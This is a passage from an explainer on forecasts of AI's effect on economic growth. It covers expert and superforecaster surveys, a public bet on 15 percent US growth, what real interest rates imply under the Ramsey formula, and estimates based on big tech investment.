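The tests have a weakness that matters more now than in 2021. Nordhaus assumed that people would remain useful alongside machines, so more machines would mean higher wages. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, wages rise at first and then collapse. An economy could therefore fail the wage test either because AI was unimportant or because it was replacing nearly everyone. The tests also work best if change is gradual. If AI suddenly became able to do most jobs, income shares that move by half a point a year would give hardly any warning.

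### Better AI, ordinary growth

Unlike forecasts of fast growth, forecasts of what AI can do have often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI system was to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Experts put the chance at 8.6 percent on average. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other forecasting questions, put it at 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

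People outside the industry have tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do, while those who expected its abilities to turn quickly into growth have overestimated output. Someone who knew in 2023 what AI would be able to do in 2026 would probably have predicted a much more visible effect on GDP than has occurred. Not every forecast fits this pattern. *AI 2027* expected faster progress in AI than occurred in 2025, and the cautious forecasts of output have not been shown to be too high or too low.

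That has at least two possible explanations. Supporters of the J-curve would say that the output will come later, because firms are still reorganising. Moll and Imas would say that the tasks AI does best were never what held the economy back. Both explanations imply the same growth for 2026, and their predictions will begin to differ only when a large share of firms have used capable AI for several years. Forecasters can learn something sooner from hours of use and time saved, which have so far risen much more slowly than AI's abilities.

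## What forecasters, bettors and markets now expect

Economists, superforecasters and most AI experts expect the American economy to keep growing at close to its usual pace, even though they expect AI to improve a great deal. Few of them think growth of 7.6 percent is at all likely, and bond prices don't suggest that investors expect it. But the companies building data centres are investing so much that they will profit only if AI becomes far more productive.

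### What the experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions were about the United States and took eight hours to answer on average. About 3 percent of the experts they contacted finished the survey. The researchers also invited Nobel Prize winners and other famous economists, but only two of them are in the final sample.

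The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. For the earlier period, eight of the nine official and private forecasts in the study's comparison are lower, at 1.9 to 2.1 percent.

Respondents then forecast growth under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, with a median of 10 percent.

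| US growth a year, 2045–2049 | Median forecast | Median if AI advances rapidly | 10th to 90th percentile in that case | Rough chance of 7.6% or more in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 7% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 6% |

The last column estimates the chance of 7.6 percent growth by fitting a bell curve to each group's median and 90th percentile, because the survey did not ask for the chance of growth above 7 percent. These estimates may be too low, because the percentiles are those of a typical member of the group. Karger and colleagues also pool all the economists' answers, which gives unusual views more influence. The pooled answers imply a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent in the rapid scenario.

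If a scenario has a 14 percent chance of happening, and growth of 7.6 percent has about a 10 percent chance within it, that scenario adds only about 1.4 percentage points to the overall chance of such growth. The slower scenarios would add a little more, so economists as a group see perhaps a one or two percent chance that American growth will average 7.6 percent in the late 2040s. The chance for the world economy would presumably be lower.

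Some individual forecasts were far from the medians. Bayesian Investor, who took part in the institute's forecasting as a superforecaster, predicted American growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy more than 250 times as large. He thought growth had a 90 percent chance of exceeding 11 percent a year.

### Why the forecasts differ

Cunningham, who collected the forecasts of AI and growth discussed earlier, thought people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They attribute about 84 percent of the spread in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent to disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth, and only 0.3 percent to disagreement about how likely each level is.

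That last number is so small partly because economists expect AI to make little difference to growth. Their median growth forecast for these years is 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. An economist who moved 50 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid would raise the growth forecast by only about 0.65 percentage points. The same change would raise the forecast far more for someone who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 20 percent.

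*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that economists most often argued that new technologies take decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Others in that group doubted that American GDP would still mean much in such a world, or even that the United States would still exist.

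It is odd that growth would still be only 3.5 percent some 15 years after machines could do most work as cheaply as people, since growth is several times faster in the models of full automation. Respondents were told that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI, and 15 years of such obstacles might explain the low forecasts. But some respondents may not have fully imagined the scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Their sample may also have missed the AI developers with the boldest expectations.

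Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) likewise suggests that the two groups differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views of AI. It notes that they have remained far apart even when they had incentives to agree. If so, better AI alone may not narrow the disagreement much until it raises economic output.

### Newer forecasts

The survey closed before most of AI's advances in 2026, so the 14 percent figure may be out of date. A related panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher chance but made similar growth forecasts. Even if economists now gave that scenario a 50 percent chance, the same calculation would put the chance of 7.6 percent growth at about 5 percent.

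Forecasts of AI itself have moved faster. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2037 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). This is a change for superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress more than the experts did over the 18 months to October 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

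In March 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in about 2028, down from about 2060 four years earlier, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Someone could accept that date and still agree with the economists about what such AI would do to GDP, so it isn't a forecast of fast growth.

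In October 2026 the institute reported that about 80 percent of each group it asked thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The question wasn't about GDP, and the economy could grow somewhat faster without changing the world much. But several years of explosive growth would be hard to reconcile with so little change.

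In a much bolder scenario reported in the same article, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", though he called the idea outlandish. From about $32 trillion in 2026, that would take growth of roughly 8 percent a year, or about 6 percent in real terms if the $44 trillion includes ordinary inflation. So even Clark's outlandish scenario has growth close to 7.6 percent a year, and only in one country for four years.

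Short-term forecasts are well below 7.6 percent. Gad Levanon, a labour economist, expects the American economy to grow 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That is high by recent standards but about half of 7.6 percent. The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.4 percent in 2027, assuming that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, Kurtenbach reports.

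Macroeconomists surveyed by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School in late 2026 also expected growth to continue. The most common prediction was that the next American recession would begin in 2029 or later, and respondents thought a collapse in AI spending would be its most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

### A bet on 15 percent growth

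Some people have staked money on their forecasts. In August 2026 five people bet on whether American GDP per person, after inflation, would rise by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only above the prior peak. Marginal Revolution published the stakes:

| Position | Bettors and stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Growth will reach 15% | William MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 | $60,000 |
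| It will not | Benjamin Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 | $240,000 |

The fast-growth side wins $240,000 if it is right and loses $60,000 if it is wrong. It breaks even at a probability $p$ where

$$240{,}000\,p = 60{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which gives 20 percent. But nobody in the bet need believe that the chance is 20 percent. MacAskill's side should accept if they think it is higher, and Moll's side if they think it is lower. Moll, who with Imas expects bottlenecks to hold growth to 4 or 5 percent, might have accepted much worse odds. In a market with many traders, people who thought the price was wrong could keep betting until it moved. Here, five people agreed on one price.

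An extra dollar would also be worth more in one outcome than in the other. A bettor who would be twice as rich in a boom as without one might value an extra dollar half as much. If so, winning $240,000 in a boom is worth the same to that person as winning $120,000 in ordinary times, and the break-even chance rises to 33 percent. A worker who expected AI to halve her income would value the winnings more, and could reasonably bet on fast growth as insurance even if she thought its chance was just 11 percent. Participants may also value the publicity for their views, and a catastrophe that prevented anyone from collecting would distort the odds further.

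Even a true probability of 20 percent would be weak evidence about whether the world economy will grow 7.6 percent a year. If world output tripled in 15 years at a steady pace, the United States might never have a year of 15 percent growth. If growth instead started at 3 percent and doubled every six years, output would also triple in that time, but growth would not reach 15 percent until about 2041. So someone who expects world output to triple could sensibly bet on Moll's side. Conversely, the United States could have one year of very fast growth, as it did during the mobilisation for the Second World War, without the world economy growing nearly as fast.

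### What interest rates should show

Bond markets offer a much larger bet on growth. People who expect to be far richer in 15 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand higher interest. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey formula:

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here $r$ is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, $g$ is the growth of consumption per person, and $\rho$ measures impatience. $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When $\theta$ is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

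World growth of 3 percent a year is about 2.1 percent per person, and growth of 7.6 percent is about 6.6 percent per person. With $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\theta$ at 1, the real interest rate would be 3.1 percent at the slower growth rate and 7.6 percent at the faster one, where it equals world growth only by coincidence. With $\theta$ at 2, the rates would be 5.2 and 14.2 percent.

Actual rates are much lower. In May 2026, 30-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid 2.7 percent a year, according to Wachter and Wachter. If investors were sure that the world economy would grow 7.6 percent a year for 15 years and 3 percent a year for the next 15, the formula with $\theta$ at 1 would give a 30-year rate of about 5.4 percent.

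Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They add that fear of extinction should also raise rates, because people who don't expect to survive have no reason to save. Using data from many countries, they find that long-term real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. They concluded in 2023 that rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI, safe or dangerous, within about 30 years. Anyone who correctly expected it sooner could profit by betting that rates would rise.

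*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if investors had come to expect a boom. In a simple model, the fall means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. But the number of releases was limited, and other news moved bonds in the same weeks.

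Low interest rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of a boom, but much weaker evidence that they consider one impossible. If investors gave the 15-year boom a 20 percent chance and expected ordinary growth otherwise, the formula's 30-year rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point. Changes in government debt, central bank policy or the savings of ageing populations could easily hide a rise that small.

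The formula also does not account for an unequal boom. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, most savers would not expect to be much richer and would have little reason to save less. Bond investors may also be wrong about AI. Few of them plan 30 years ahead, and those who expect a boom may prefer to buy shares in AI companies.

### What investment implies

Wachter and Wachter start instead from what companies spend, and ask how much more productive AI must have become for that investment to break even. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested a combined $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. Including an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027, their investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion.

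They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so if the $155 billion in 2022 only replaced old equipment, the companies had $620 billion of it to begin with. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to its productivity, and they must also keep replacing what wears out. The productivity multiple is then

$$\left(\frac{2452}{620} + 0.75\right) \div 1.75 \approx 2.7$$

Wachter and Wachter next suppose that two more jumps of the same size might follow, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance.

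| Scenario | Assumed chance | AI's addition to GDP by 2030 | Points a year, as published | The same, compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further jump | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One jump | 50% | 19.7% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Two jumps | 25% | 58.2% | 8.3 | 6.8 |

The published yearly figures are the totals divided by seven, which overstates fast growth. The American economy would grow by almost 9 percent a year in the top scenario, including ordinary growth of 2 percent. The 25 percent chance of that scenario comes from the 50 percent chances that Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not from investment data.

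Wachter and Wachter also estimate from share prices that long-run growth will be about 7 percent a year, close to 7.6. In a standard formula, dividend growth equals the return investors require minus the dividend yield. They put the required return at about 8 percent after inflation, and dividends are about 1 percent of share prices, which leaves growth of 7 percent. In their model, AI productivity grows this fast on average if it jumps another 2.7-fold about once every 25 years.

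This forecast is for the AI sector, however, and applies to the whole economy only once AI makes up nearly all of it. Even in the scenario with two jumps, AI's expected contribution averages about 4.7 percent a year from 2024 to 2050. The 7 percent also depends on how companies pay their shareholders. When companies buy back shares, dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. If they bought back 2 percent of their shares a year, the same calculation would imply total growth of about 5 percent.

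The larger risk is that the companies are wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment may be a bubble, like the one in the late 1990s, when telecoms firms laid far too much optical fibre. Or each company may be building for a market that only one of them can win. They repeat the calculation for each company as if it alone would survive, and get multiples from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These multiples measure how optimistic each company is, but not whether its optimism is justified. One of the two also works for the investment firm Point72.

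Econbrowser reports that the largest cloud companies now plan to invest $500 billion more in 2027 than in 2026, while Wachter and Wachter assumed an increase of $335 billion. The larger increase would imply an even bigger productivity jump in their model, and it would also make a collapse in AI spending more damaging.

The model helps explain how companies could expect so much while interest rates stay low. Jumps in productivity are rare and unpredictable, so a safe bond remains valuable in the many years without a jump. In one version, the possibility of jumps raises expected consumption growth by nearly four percentage points a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a point if people are moderately averse to risk, and by almost two points if they are less averse. Faster growth could also make government debt safer, which would partly offset the rise in bond yields.

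ARK Invest, an American fund manager, expects AI, robotics and other technologies to raise world growth to about 7 percent a year by the end of the decade, the closest published forecast to 7.6 percent. At that rate, world output would triple in a little over 16 years. But ARK sells funds that hold shares in the companies it expects to cause this growth. The OECD forecasts world growth of 3.3 percent for 2028, so for both forecasts to be right, growth would have to double in about two years.
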